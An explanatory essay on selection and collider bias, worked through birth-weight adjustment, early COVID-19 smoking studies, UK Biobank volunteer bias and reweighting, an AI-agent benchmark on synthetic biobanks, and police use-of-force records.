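Researchers can condition on birth weight by restricting the study to light babies, or by keeping every baby and adding birth weight to a regression. Both methods can open the path through U, but they may give different estimates. Restricting the 1991 data to light babies gives a risk ratio of 0.8. Adjusting for the two weight groups with a standard weighted average gives about 1.07, because it combines 0.8 for light babies with 1.8 for heavier ones. Smoking then looks almost harmless, and readers who see only the average can't tell that the association runs in opposite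 directions in the two groups.

Adjusting for birth weight may also leave out part of the harm smoking causes. If low weight itself kills some babies, smoking causes some deaths by making babies lighter, and a comparison of babies of equal weight excludes this effect. A researcher interested only in the remaining effect can estimate it properly only by also accounting for the shared causes of low weight and death.

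Hernán and colleagues treat restriction and adjustment together because both condition on a common effect. Authors who define selection bias by how people enter the sample apply the term only to restriction. When researchers only adjust for birth weight, nobody is missing from the data, and the error lies in the analysis. *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies* (Schisterman, Cole and Platt, 2009) uses another term, overadjustment bias, for controlling a variable on the causal path between exposure and outcome, whether by regression, stratification or restriction. The Society for Epidemiologic Research adds that some authors, for example in the textbook *Modern Epidemiology*, do not separate selection bias from confounding as sharply as Hernán and colleagues do.

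An analyst with complete birth records can take birth weight out of the regression, but researchers whose data come only from intensive care units for very premature babies do not have that option. Joseph and colleagues cite one such study, in which high blood pressure in the mother appeared to lower a newborn's odds of death by 23%. Data on babies born later in pregnancy could correct that impression, but the database did not include them.

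## Smoking and COVID-19: studying only the tested and the hospitalized

Missing records also caused problems early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Tests were scarce, so researchers mostly had infection data on people who had managed to get a test or were ill enough to be in a hospital. Smokers were surprisingly rare among these patients. The review *Smoking, SARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19* reports that only 6.5% of the 5,960 hospital patients in 13 Chinese studies smoked, well below the national rate.

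A widely discussed study from the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris first circulated in 2020. In *Lower Rate of Daily Smokers With Symptomatic COVID-19*, Miyara, Tubach and colleagues (2022) asked patients about smoking using the same questionnaire as a national survey. Daily smokers made up 4.1% of 340 inpatients and 6.1% of 139 outpatients. After adjusting for age and sex, both figures were about a quarter (0.24) of the rate expected from the national survey.

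Some scientists suspected that nicotine was protecting smokers. Nicotine acts on receptors that can reduce inflammation in the lungs, and it may alter ACE2, the protein the virus uses to enter cells. *Activation of the Cholinergic Anti-Inflammatory Pathway as a Novel Therapeutic Strategy* reports that French researchers planned to test nicotine patches, while the World Health Organization urged caution about unproven claims.

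### How testing and admission could hide smokers

Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, illustrate the problem with a simplified picture of Britain before late April 2020, when tests went to frontline health workers and to other people ill enough to need a hospital. The diagram is

health work → test ← severe symptoms.

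The tested health workers include many mild cases, whereas everyone else in the sample is seriously ill. Working in health care therefore seems to protect against severe disease, even if health workers' heavier exposure to the virus makes severe disease more likely.

Smoking can influence testing through coughing, a route described in *Potential Bias in Assessing the Tobacco/Nicotine—COVID-19 Association*:

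smoking → cough → test ← infection.

Smokers often cough for reasons unrelated to the virus, so uninfected smokers get tested more often than uninfected nonsmokers. Suppose 20% of infected people get tested, whether or not they smoke, compared with 4% of uninfected smokers and 2% of uninfected nonsmokers. By the cross-product rule, studying only tested people multiplies the odds ratio by (0.20 × 0.02) / (0.04 × 0.20) = 0.5. Smoking would then seem to halve the odds of infection even if it had no effect. *Assessing Smoking Status and Risk of SARS-CoV-2 Infection* reports an adjusted odds ratio of 0.51 among tested American veterans, comparing current smokers with those who had never smoked.

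Health workers can distort the results in another way. If they smoke less than other people and get more tests, the diagram is

smoking ← health work → test ← infection.

In an invented population of one million, 10% are health workers. Of these, 10% smoke, compared with 30% of everyone else. In both groups, the virus has infected 1% of smokers and 1% of nonsmokers. Health workers get tested at a rate of 90% if infected and 20% if uninfected, compared with 10% and 1% for everyone else.

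| | People | Share who smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 1,000,000 | 28% |
| Positive tests | 1,800 | 20% |
| Negative tests | 28,710 | 16% |

Smokers are under-represented among the patients compared with the general population, the comparison the Paris researchers made. But comparing positive tests with negative ones, as in the study of veterans, gives an odds ratio of 1.3, which makes smoking look harmful. This is because health workers account for half of the positive tests but more than two thirds of the negative ones.

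In Paris, 51.5% of the outpatients were health workers, but this cannot explain most of the low smoking rate. If none of the health workers had smoked, the rate would have been about half lower than expected, and it was three quarters lower. Among the other outpatients, it was still only about a third (0.32) of the expected rate.

Hospital admission works as it did in Berkson's example:

smoking → heart and lung disease → admission ← COVID-19.

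Suppose COVID-19 carries a 10% chance of hospital admission, and other illnesses independently carry a 2% chance for smokers and a 1% chance for nonsmokers. The odds ratio between smoking and COVID-19 among inpatients is then 0.54 times its true value. Miyara and colleagues cite an Italian study in which 4.1% of patients with COVID-19 smoked, compared with 16% of other patients, an odds ratio of 0.22. This selection effect could explain the whole difference only if other illnesses put smokers in the hospital more than four times as often as nonsmokers.

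The Paris researchers avoided this problem by comparing their inpatients with the general public, but they left out patients in intensive care, who were too ill to interview. If smoking makes COVID-19 worse, some of the missing smokers may have been among those patients.

### Who got a test in UK Biobank

Griffith and colleagues measured how selective COVID-19 testing was among participants in UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers. In April 2020, 1,410 of its 486,967 participants had test data. For each of 2,556 characteristics, the researchers ran a separate regression to see whether it predicted having a test. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, 811 (32%) did. These included frailty, medication, income, education, air pollution and diet. One of the strongest predictors was a genetic measure of ancestry, which complicates any comparison of infection rates between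 ethnic groups.

The tested participants were not a random sample of the cohort, but not all 811 characteristics would necessarily produce misleading results. A trait that raises the risk of COVID-19 will also predict testing, because infection leads people to seek tests. Many of the traits also overlap, so poor health alone could explain why a large number of them predict testing.

To find out how large the bias could be, Griffith and colleagues modeled the probability of selection as

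P(S = 1 | A, Y) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂Y + β₃AY,

where A is smoking and Y is infection. They assumed that smoking had no effect on infection. Following the French report, they set the smoking rate at 27% in the population and 5% in the sample, then varied the remaining values. In 40% of the combinations, selection alone produced an odds ratio above 2 or below 0.5.

That 40% depends on the range of values they tried and includes cases where smoking looked harmful, so it is not the probability that the French result was spurious. They also took the effect of smoking on selection to be 0.22, which is the gap between the two smoking rates, not a gap in the chance of selection. The exercise shows that large spurious associations are possible but gives little idea of how likely they are.

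In data from a British symptom-tracking app, the association between COVID-19 and ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, changed substantially with the sample. In early data, users who took the drugs had more than four times the odds of reporting COVID-19. In a later and larger dataset, they were about twice as likely to report it. Among users who had taken a test, the drugs looked slightly protective, if they had any effect. Griffith and colleagues consider differences in selection the simplest explanation.

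### Whole cohorts, genes and a trial of nicotine

Later studies followed whole cohorts whose smoking habits had been recorded before the pandemic. Galanti, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *Current tobacco use and COVID-19 diagnoses in a cohort of adult clients*, linked the dental records of 424,386 Stockholm residents to health registers. The study included people whether or not they had been tested, but counted infected people who were never tested as uninfected. Smokers were still less likely than people who used no tobacco to be diagnosed with COVID-19 (risk ratio 0.68) or admitted to a hospital with it (0.60).

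Testing alone could explain the first figure only if doctors missed about a third of the infections in smokers that they would have found if the patients had not smoked. But the association appeared both before June 2020, when people needed a prescription for a test, and afterward, when they could request a test themselves. It was only somewhat stronger in the earlier period.

The same data count against the idea that nicotine protects people from COVID-19. Snus is a moist oral tobacco that delivers plenty of nicotine without smoke, and its users had a higher risk than people who used no tobacco, by 9% among men and 15% among women. Galanti and colleagues also cite a randomized trial in which nicotine patches did not affect mortality among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. Random assignment avoids the bias that comes from who gets tested or admitted, but the patients were already very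 ill, so the trial could not show whether nicotine prevents infection.

Genetic studies also give little support to the idea that smoking protects people. They use inherited variants that make people more likely to smoke, or to smoke heavily, as a natural experiment. *Smoking and COVID-19 outcomes* (Clift, von Ende and colleagues, 2021) covered 421,469 UK Biobank participants, whether or not they had taken a test. Current smokers had 1.8 times the odds of hospital admission for COVID-19 compared with never-smokers, and a genetic tendency to start smoking was also associated with more admissions (odds ratio 1.6). Another genetic study, *Smoking is significantly associated with increased risk of COVID-19* (Rosoff, Yoo and Lohoff, 2021), found an odds ratio of 3.5 for admission.

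Genetic evidence suggests that smoking has little or no effect on infection itself. *Cigarette smoking and SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Caspersen, Hernáez and colleagues, 2026) studied 75,735 Norwegian parents at a time when anyone could get a test, and smokers were no less likely to take one. Among current smokers, those who smoked more were less likely to test positive. But in a large international dataset, genetic variants linked to heavier smoking had almost no association with infection (odds ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.95 to 1.09). This result does not rule out a causal effect, because the variants may also affect infection in other ways, and Caspersen and colleagues found signs that they do.

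The British and Swedish results for hospital admission are still hard to reconcile. Only 51 of the 968 British admissions were current smokers, and the Swedish study counted former smokers as people who used no tobacco. But combining former smokers with never-smokers would raise the British comparison group's admission rate by only about a quarter, far too little to lower the British estimate of 1.8 to the Swedish estimate of 0.6. *A Complex Interplay* describes a review of studies published up to August 2021, in which 26 linked smoking to less infection, 20 linked it to more, and 7 found no association.

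Several other explanations could account for parts of the pattern. One is that hospitals record smoking poorly, as Berlin and Thomas (2020) argue in *Does Smoking Protect against Being Hospitalized for COVID-19?*. That may explain some low figures from medical records, but the Paris researchers interviewed their patients, and the Swedish records predate the pandemic. When Miyara and colleagues counted everyone with missing information as a smoker, the ratio for outpatients rose only from 0.24 to 0.43.

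Another explanation is adjustment for illnesses that smoking causes. Clift and colleagues note that OpenSAFELY, a large study of English health records, found a higher risk of COVID-19 death among current smokers after adjusting for age and sex. *Association between smoking, e-cigarette use and severe COVID-19* reports that the study's hazard ratio, which compares death rates, was 0.89 after further adjustment for smoking-related illness. This is the same problem as adjusting for birth weight, because these illnesses are one way smoking could make COVID-19 more deadly.

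Studies that use questionnaires also select for people who answer them. Kramer, Zhu and colleagues, in *New insights into the paradox between smoking and the risk of SARS-CoV-2*, found an odds ratio of 0.85 for current smokers in a Dutch cohort. But smokers were less likely to answer the COVID-19 questions, and the people who didn't answer had more of the other risk factors for infection.

The early studies of tested and hospitalized patients were therefore not good evidence that smoking protects people from COVID-19. Selection through testing is a plausible explanation for some of their results, but it doesn't easily explain why the association persisted in Stockholm and among heavier smokers in Norway. Differences in behavior, or tests that miss more infections in smokers, may also have contributed.

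### When the causes of selection are unmeasured

If researchers have data on the people left out, they can use inverse probability weighting. Clift and colleagues did this in their analysis of infection, weighting participants by the inverse of their estimated chance of getting a test. But Griffith and colleagues point out that UK Biobank lacks key predictors of testing, such as symptoms and how readily people seek care, so these weights cannot remove all the bias.

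Researchers can instead calculate how much selection of a given strength could change the result. One method, which Griffith and colleagues attribute to Aronow and Lee, assumes that the weights lie between two chosen limits. Suppose 20% of a sample smokes, and nobody was more than three times as likely to be included as anyone else. The population's smoking rate must then be between 8% and 43%. Census figures or other external data can narrow this range.

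Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, give a limit for risk ratios. Let U stand for the unmeasured factors behind selection. The observed risk ratio divided by the true risk ratio in the whole population is at most

**[r₁s₁ / (r₁ + s₁ − 1)] × [r₀s₀ / (r₀ + s₀ − 1)],**

where the subscripts 1 and 0 refer to exposed and unexposed people. In each group, r is the highest risk of the outcome at any level of U divided by the lowest. The other two numbers describe how U is related to selection:

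- s₁ is the largest factor by which any level of U is more common among selected exposed people than among unselected ones.
- s₀ is the largest factor by which any level of U is more common among unselected unexposed people than among selected ones.

Neither bracket can exceed the smaller of its r and s, so a factor that strongly influences selection but barely predicts the outcome causes little bias.

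The formula applies when the observed ratio is too high, so if an exposure looks protective, researchers first swap the two groups. For the veterans, an odds ratio of 0.51 for smokers becomes 1.96 for people who have never smoked, and 1.96 can serve as a rough risk ratio. Suppose U is having symptoms, and the four numbers are as follows.

| | Never smoked ("exposed") | Current smokers ("unexposed") |
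|---|---|---|
| Infection risk with symptoms divided by risk without (r) | 5 | 2 |
| Share with symptoms, tested / untested | 60% / 20% | 60% / 40% |
| Link between symptoms and selection (s) | 60 / 20 = 3 | 60 / 40 = 1.5 |
| Value of the bracket | 2.14 | 1.20 |

For smokers, s compares the shares without symptoms, which are 60% among the untested and 40% among the tested. The limit is 2.14 × 1.20 = 2.57. Dividing 1.96 by 2.57 gives 0.76, so people who had never smoked might have only 0.76 times the smokers' risk. Selection of this strength could therefore make smoking look protective even if it raised the risk of infection by about 30%.

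Smith and VanderWeele also provide a shortcut for readers who have no values to put into the formula. If the four numbers are equal, each must be at least

√R + √(R − √R)

for selection to explain away an observed risk ratio R. For the veterans, this is about 2.1. Symptoms could easily be that strongly related to both infection and testing, so the veterans' result is weak evidence that smoking protects anyone.

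Other findings are much harder to attribute to selection bias. A Brazilian study found an odds ratio of 73.1 between Zika virus infection in pregnancy and microcephaly, an abnormally small head in the baby. The study missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion, and women's access to medical care may have influenced which pregnancies ended that way. Smith and VanderWeele calculate that plausible differences in access could not reduce the ratio below 48.4. If all four numbers were equal, each would have to be about 16.6 to explain away the association.

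The calculation assumes that U captures everything linking selection to the outcome within each exposure group. In the smoking example, infected and uninfected people with the same smoking status and symptoms must be equally likely to get a test. This assumption would fail if people sought tests after contact with a known case, unless U included such contact. Smith and VanderWeele make no assumptions about the number of unmeasured factors or how they interact, but they do assume no uncontrolled confounding or measurement error. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) extends the approach to selection bias, confounding and measurement error together. These limits are the most bias that such factors could cause, and the actual bias may be much smaller.

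### Checks against known associations

Researchers can also look for selection bias with a negative control, a variable they know has no effect on infection. If it is associated with infection in the sample, selection or some other bias must be responsible. Griffith and colleagues suggest a similar check on pairs of risk factors that should be unrelated in the population.

*Negative Association Between Smoking and Positive SARS-CoV-2 Testing*, a Swiss study of outpatients who took tests, found that smokers tested positive less often, but so did health workers, women, and people with respiratory disease or weakened immune systems. These traits are unlikely to all protect against the virus, and easier access to tests could explain much of the pattern. The comparisons are only informal negative controls, because people who knew they were at risk may have taken more care to avoid infection.

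A good negative control must also influence selection much as the exposure does. Suppose hay fever has no effect on infection but doubles uninfected people's chance of getting a test, as smoking did in the coughing example. Its odds ratio among tested people would also be 0.5, which would be a good reason to distrust the same figure for smoking. Month of birth probably has no effect on who gets tested, so it would show no association with infection even if testing had badly distorted the results for smoking.

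## UK Biobank: half a million volunteers

Several of the COVID-19 studies used UK Biobank, whose participants had already selected themselves by agreeing to join. Between 2006 and 2010, the project wrote to 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived within about 25 miles of one of its 22 assessment centers. It asked them to visit a center, answer questionnaires, give biological samples and let researchers follow their health records. About 503,000 did so, a response rate of 5.45%.

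Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*, compared these volunteers with people who did not respond and with national surveys. About 9% of people aged 60 and over joined, compared with 3% of people aged 40 to 44. The share who joined was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived. Volunteers were also healthier than other people of the same age.

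| Ages 45 to 54 | UK Biobank | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Current smokers, men | 15% | 22% |
| Current smokers, women | 11% | 20% |
| Obesity, women | 23% | 32% |
| Cardiovascular disease, men | 4.6% | 10.9% |
| Cardiovascular disease, women | 2.4% | 10.3% |

At ages 70 to 74, the volunteers' death rate was 46% below the national rate for men and 56% below it for women. A few differences went in the opposite direction, including prostate cancer, which was more common than in the country as a whole, perhaps because men who volunteer for health studies also tend to get tested.

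Researchers agree that they cannot use such a cohort to estimate how common smoking or heart disease is in Britain. They dispute whether associations found in the cohort generalize widely, as Fry and colleagues thought they might.

### The argument over representative samples

In 2013 the epidemiologists Kenneth Rothman, John Gallacher and Elizabeth Hatch published an article called "Why representativeness should be avoided". Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) describe this side of the debate in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*. On this view, a study of causes needs an exposure that is unrelated to other influences on the outcome, rather than a representative sample, and careful design can achieve that even in an unusual group of people. A randomized trial among volunteers is one example, but UK Biobank did not assign exposures such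 as smoking or exercise to its participants.

The timing of the study also helps. UK Biobank recorded exposures first and deaths later, so a death could not influence who joined. Volunteering can still be a collider, but only through something that also leads to death, such as existing illness:

smoking → volunteering ← poor health → death.

The main empirical support came in 2020 from David Batty and colleagues, who compared risk factors for death in UK Biobank with those in 18 English and Scottish cohorts, whose surveys had an average response rate of 68%. According to *Exploring health in the UK Biobank*, the associations were in the same direction in both sources but differed in size.

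On the other side, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, used a simulation to show that volunteering can create associations from nothing. They generated populations of 9 million people, of whom about 500,000 volunteered. The diagram was

genetic score → trait → volunteering ← outcome,

so the score had no effect on the outcome. In one scenario, a difference of one standard deviation in the trait or the outcome changed the odds of volunteering by a factor of 1.8, and the score explained 4% of the variation in the trait. None of the 100 simulated studies had a 95% interval that included the correct answer of zero. With a factor of 1.5 and a score that explained 1% of the variation, 89 did.

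However, the average estimate in the first scenario was only −0.006, meaning that a score one standard deviation higher went with an outcome 0.006 standard deviations lower. The intervals excluded zero because the samples were very large. The bias was small partly because, in the simulation, the trait and the outcome each multiplied the odds of volunteering. When only one person in 18 volunteers, that is almost the same as multiplying the probability, and selection of that kind barely changes an association, as in the third hospital of the first example. The bias matters more for small effects. When the score had a true effect of 0.020, the average estimate was 0.013, about a third too low.

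Munafò and colleagues also report an example from a cohort of British mothers. A genetic score for smoking was unrelated to having a university degree among 7,046 mothers (odds ratio 1.01), but was associated with it among the 791 in a more selective sub-study (odds ratio 1.20, 95% interval 1.02 to 1.41). Smokers were less likely to be in the sub-study and graduates more likely, as the collider explanation requires. But the score raised the odds of smoking by only 7%, so selection on smoking should have changed the odds ratio by around 1%, much less than the roughly 20% observed. Most of the difference is probably due to chance, unless the score affects participation in some other way.

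### Genes that seem to differ between men and women

A stronger test uses a negative control. Children inherit variants on the autosomes, the 22 pairs of chromosomes other than X and Y, independently of their sex, so these variants should be about equally common in men and women in the whole population. Sex also influences who volunteers, which makes it more useful here than month of birth was for COVID-19 testing.

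Pirastu, Cordioli and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic analyses identify widespread sex-differential participation bias*, searched for autosomal variants associated with sex in about 3.3 million people and found them at more than 158 places in the genome. Near the gene FTO, a variant that increases body weight was slightly more common in men (odds ratio 1.02). If 42% of women's copies of the gene had this variant, for example, 42.5% of men's would. Pirastu remarked in NSHG-PM's *Biobanks Beware* that the finding "would have looked perfectly legit" if the two groups had been patients and healthy controls.

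The proposed explanation is

sex → volunteering ← body weight ← FTO variant.

This produces an association only if weight affects men's willingness to take part differently from women's. *A theory-based practical solution to correct for sex-differential participation bias* shows that a variant's apparent effect on sex is proportional to the difference between its effects on participation in the two sexes. This difference is the interaction from the cross-product rule. The test can therefore miss a great deal. Benonisdottir and Kong (2023) point out in *Studying the genetics of participation using footprints left on the ascertained genotypes* that it cannot find variants that influence participation equally in both sexes.

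Other researchers have questioned whether participation explains the differences within UK Biobank. *Amplification is the primary mode of gene-by-sex interaction in complex human traits* cites work that traced many of them to a laboratory artifact, in which probes meant for autosomal genes also stuck to the sex chromosomes. It adds that Benonisdottir and Kong found no sex-specific genetic influences on joining UK Biobank. *Polygenic signals of sex differences in selection in humans* reports that differences remained after controlling for such artifacts, and interprets them as natural selection, with some variants affecting survival or reproduction differently in the two sexes. Survival also affects who can be in the sample, so the diagram has the same shape whether people are missing because they died or because they did not respond to the invitation. *Drivers of systemic male-female allele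 frequency divergence in humans* acknowledges that the effects of survival and participation are hard to tell apart.

### Reweighting the genetic results

If volunteering causes the sex differences, making the sample more representative should shrink them. Schoeler, Speed and colleagues tried this with inverse probability weighting in *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* (2023). They compared UK Biobank with 21,816 respondents to the Health Survey for England on 14 variables, including age, sex, education, income, employment, smoking, drinking, body size and overall health. They used these variables and their interactions to estimate each volunteer's chance of taking part.

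Without weights, common genetic variants appeared to explain 2.1% of the variation in sex. With weights the figure fell to 1.2%, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Of 49 variants that earlier research had linked to sex, 18 had significantly weaker associations after weighting and 3 had significantly stronger ones. This supports the idea that participation explains part of the pattern, although weighting also made the estimates much less precise.

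Schoeler and colleagues then reran genetic analyses of 19 traits. The table includes heritability (the share of a trait's variation that genetic variants explain) and genetic correlation (how far the same variants influence two traits). Mendelian randomization uses variants to estimate the effect of one trait on another. A "significant" change is one that remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

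| Quantity | Number compared | Example of a large change | Significant changes | Changes of sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of single variants | 1,690 | 42% changed by at least a fifth | Not listed | None |
| Heritability | 18 | Body mass index: 0.24 to 0.19 | 5 | Not applicable |
| Genetic correlations | 153 | Insomnia and risk taking: 0.02 to 0.31 | 5 | 17, none significant |
| Mendelian randomization estimates | 234 | Fruit eating on LDL cholesterol: 0.03 to −0.12 | 2 | 2, neither significant |

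The first row is less alarming than it looks, because for a variant that only just reaches the usual significance threshold, the loss of precision alone would change the estimate by a fifth or more about 40% of the time. The clearer changes were in behavior and social position, especially education, while blood pressure and cholesterol changed little. Consistent with this, the study also found that the variants associated with joining UK Biobank largely overlap with those for education (genetic correlation 0.85).

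### Weights from the census

Van Alten and colleagues built their weights from the 2011 census, which had a response rate of 95%. They took a 5% sample of census records and kept the 687,491 people whose age and place of residence would have made them eligible for an invitation. They then modeled participation using year of birth, sex, ethnicity, education, employment, region, home ownership, number of cars, self-reported health and whether the person lived alone, along with interactions between these variables.

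The census records both variables in each pair, so they could also check associations directly. All 21 associations they tested differed between UK Biobank and the eligible population. The table shows three of these in percentage points, using the midpoints of the published intervals.

| Comparison | Eligible population | UK Biobank, unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Having paid work: people in poor health minus others | −50 | −30 |
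| Being in poor health: born before 1950 minus born later | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Being born before 1950: women minus men | +1.0 | −2.5 |

The last two associations changed sign. The unweighted data would suggest that older people are slightly healthier than younger ones. Volunteering evidently does not follow the pattern of the simulation, in which each influence multiplies the odds separately. Retired people made up 34% of participants but 25% of the eligible population, and the older people who volunteered must have been unusually healthy for their age.

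Weighting removed an average of 87% of the bias in associations between yes-or-no variables. That figure overstates how well the method works, because the same variables were used to build the weights. When van Alten and colleagues left the two variables they were testing out of the weights, the reduction was about 69%. The lower figure is a better guide for researchers studying something the census does not record, but it may still be too high for traits such as personality or diet, which the remaining census variables may predict much less well than employment or home ownership.

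The results for risk factors for death support Batty's side more than the table suggests. Most associations between lifestyle and mortality changed little after weighting, as an earlier study using weights from the Health Survey for England had found. Physical inactivity was an exception. People who did no physical activity had 1.34 times the death rate of the most active group before weighting and 2.03 times afterward.

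### What the weights leave behind

The census is the external data here, so weighting removes the selection bias if the census variables separate volunteering from the exposure and the outcome.

If health itself drives volunteering, a few broad answers about health are unlikely to satisfy this condition. Two people may both describe their health as good even though one has an early illness that makes a trip to an assessment center unappealing. Suppose a group of people gave identical census answers, and one in five is frail among both those who exercise and those who don't. Frail people have a 20% risk of death over the study and the others 5%, and exercise changes neither risk. The true risk is therefore 8% for both active and inactive people.

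| | Chance of volunteering: frail / others | Frail share among volunteers | Risk of death among volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 6% / 8% | 16% | 7.4% |
| Inactive | 1% / 4% | 6% | 5.9% |

Inactivity seems to lower the risk of death by a fifth. The census weights don't correct this, because everyone in the group has the same census answers and so gets the same weight. In the real data, weighting strengthened the association between inactivity and death, and leftover selection of this kind could still be making it look weaker than it is.

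Adding more health variables would help, but this is hard with either of the sources used for the two sets of weights. The Health Survey for England records smoking, drinking and body mass index, but only about two thirds of the people approached took part. The census covers nearly everyone but records less about health, and none of those three variables. Schoeler and colleagues regard weighting as second best to recruiting a random sample.

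Weighting also costs precision. If the weights average 1, the effective sample size is

**n / (1 + variance of the weights).**

In the genetic study, the weights ranged from 0.02 to 50, and 283,749 people provided about as much information as 102,215 equally weighted people would. Van Alten and colleagues estimated that the whole cohort's effective size averages 32% of its actual size, which makes confidence intervals almost 1.8 times as wide. Weighting is still worthwhile for the employment gap, where the unweighted estimate was off by 20 points but had an interval only about one point wide. It is less useful in a search for genetic variants with tiny effects, because the loss of precision may hide more of them than the bias distorts.

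### Distorted associations and real differences

Volunteers can differ from the population in two ways, which require different responses. The association between old age and good health in UK Biobank is type 1 bias, because nobody thinks aging improves the volunteers' health.

The smaller employment gap may be partly real. Volunteers who report poor health but can travel to an assessment center are probably less ill than many people who give the same answer on a census form, so more of them may be able to work. Similarly, exercise might prevent fewer deaths among volunteers because they are healthier to begin with, which would be type 2 bias.

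The case against representative samples is strongest for the second problem. A researcher who wants to know whether an exposure can cause a disease may accept an estimate of its effect in an unrepresentative group. But that argument assumes the estimate is correct for the people studied, and collider bias can make it wrong even for them. Weighting can correct both problems if the weights account for the variables that cause them.

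### A synthetic biobank with planted selection

Nobody knows the correct answers in a real biobank, so Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues (2026), in *DrugTargetWorld*, generated 20 artificial ones to test AI agents (language models that write and run their own analysis code). Each artificial biobank has 54,000 participants and measurements of 2,941 proteins. The agents had to work out which proteins cause heart disease, but they could not observe the severity of the disease directly.

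Only 10,800 participants in each biobank have heart scans. In 12 of the 20 biobanks, the designers made severe disease and one harmless protein each raise the chance of a scan:

protein → scan ← disease severity.

They gave everyone a score based on these two factors, as well as age, body mass index and other influences, including a large random component, and scanned the top 20%. Among the people scanned, the harmless protein is therefore negatively associated with disease, so it appears protective.

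Using genetic variants does not avoid this bias, because a variant that raises the protein also raises the chance of a scan. Weighting would not fully remove it either, since unrecorded severity affects selection directly. But protein levels, diagnoses and deaths are available for all 54,000 participants, so an agent could check whether a protein that is associated with disease on the scans also predicts deaths among all of them.

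Nine agents each analyzed every biobank three times, with different budgets for simulated laboratory experiments. Each agent named the planted protein as a cause in fewer than 9% of the relevant runs (at most 3 of 36). By comparison, two agents mistook a protein that was a consequence of the disease for a cause half the time. Opus 5, the agent with the highest overall score, recovered 64% of the true causes on average.

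These results do not show that the agents understood the selection. Their instructions warned them that selection into the scanned group could make proteins look important. The planted signal was also weak. The published equation implies a correlation no stronger than about −0.1 between the protein and disease severity among people with scans, whereas two true causes in one of the biobanks had correlations above 0.3 in absolute value with a measure of disease derived from the scans. The leading agents named only three or four proteins per run, so they could easily have left this one out without suspecting selection bias.

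Margolis and colleagues also asked the agents to list misleading proteins and explain what made each one misleading. No agent averaged more than 2.87 of the 15 points for this task, but the published scores do not separate selection from the other biases. A stronger planted effect, with no warning in the instructions, would better test whether an agent can recognize a selected sample.

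## Police stops: when the exposure affects who is recorded

People enter police stop records only when an officer chooses to stop them, whereas UK Biobank participants volunteer. The officer's choice may be discriminatory. If it is, the exposure, a person's race, affects who is in the selected sample, just as the company's program affected who stayed on the staff in the sick-day example.

The economist Roland Fryer assembled some of the most detailed data on the subject for *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force* (2019). He used about five million records of pedestrian stops in New York City from 2003 to 2013, in which officers had to note any force they used, from laying hands on a person to striking them with a baton. He also used a national survey in which civilians described their contacts with police, reports of 1,316 police shootings in ten cities and counties,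 and a sample of arrests in Houston.

The 2018 revision of Fryer's 2016 working paper reports that Black and Hispanic people in the New York records were more than 50% more likely than white people to experience force. Adjusting for 125 variables lowered the odds ratios to 1.18 for Black people and 1.12 for Hispanic people. In the national survey, the odds ratios were 2.8 and 1.8. There was no such difference in shootings. In Houston, officers were 27% less likely to shoot at Black suspects than at suspects who were neither Black nor Hispanic, but the estimate was imprecise and not statistically significant.

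Black people made up 58% of the New York stops but about a quarter of the city's population. Fryer acknowledged that studying only what happens during interactions can misrepresent people's total experience with police. But he found that the evidence of bias in who gets stopped was large assuming police stop people for no particular reason, and very small assuming they are trying to prevent violent crime.

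### How biased stops can hide biased force

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argued that such comparisons among stopped people understate discrimination. Their diagram contains the path

race → stop ← suspicion → force,

as well as arrows from race to force and from stop to force. Suspicion includes an officer's sense of threat, which police records do not fully capture. The target population is all encounters, meaning every occasion on which police see a civilian. The effect of race is the difference it would make if a comparable person of another race, behaving in the same way, took the civilian's place.

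Suppose officers in a city see 10,000 minority civilians and 10,000 white civilians, and the two groups behave alike. In each group, 1,000 people look threatening, 2,000 look slightly suspicious and the rest look ordinary. Officers stop everyone who looks threatening. They also stop minority civilians who look slightly suspicious, but not white civilians who look slightly suspicious.

| | Minority civilians | White civilians |
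|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Stops of threatening people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 240 (24%) | 200 (20%) |
| Stops of slightly suspicious people | 2,000 | 0 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 120 (6%) | 0 |
| Uses of force per 100 stops | 12 | 20 |
| Uses of force per 100 encounters | 3.6 | 2.0 |

Officers use more force against threatening people from the minority than against threatening white people. They also use force against 120 people from the minority whom they would have ignored had those people been white. In the stop records, however, officers appear to treat white people more harshly, because most of the 2,000 extra stops of people from the minority end without force and so lower the share of that group's stops in which force is used.

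### Correcting the New York estimates

Let m be the share of minority stops in which officers use force, w the same share for white stops, and ρ the share of minority stops that would not have happened to a white civilian. Knox and colleagues show that, on average,

**force due to race per minority stop = m − (1 − ρ)w.**

The second term is the force that would have occurred if the stopped minority civilians had been white. In that case, officers would not have made a share ρ of the stops, and they would have used force at the white rate in the rest. In the invented city, ρ is 2/3, so the formula gives 0.12 − (1/3 × 0.20) = 0.053. This difference represents 160 of the 360 uses of force against minority civilians, made up of 40 extra uses against threatening people and all 120 uses against slightly suspicious people.

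The average effect among everyone stopped, including white people, is harder to estimate. It depends on how often officers use force against minority civilians they would have stopped regardless of race, and stop records do not identify those civilians. Knox and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest and highest values that fit the data. In the invented city, these are 2 and 8 percentage points, and the true value is 5.

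The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- Officers record every stop in which they use force.
- They never stop a white person in a situation where they would let a minority civilian pass.
- Force is at least as likely in stops that would happen regardless of race as in stops that depend on race.
- Once the analysis accounts for the recorded circumstances, officers encounter minority and white civilians in equivalent situations.

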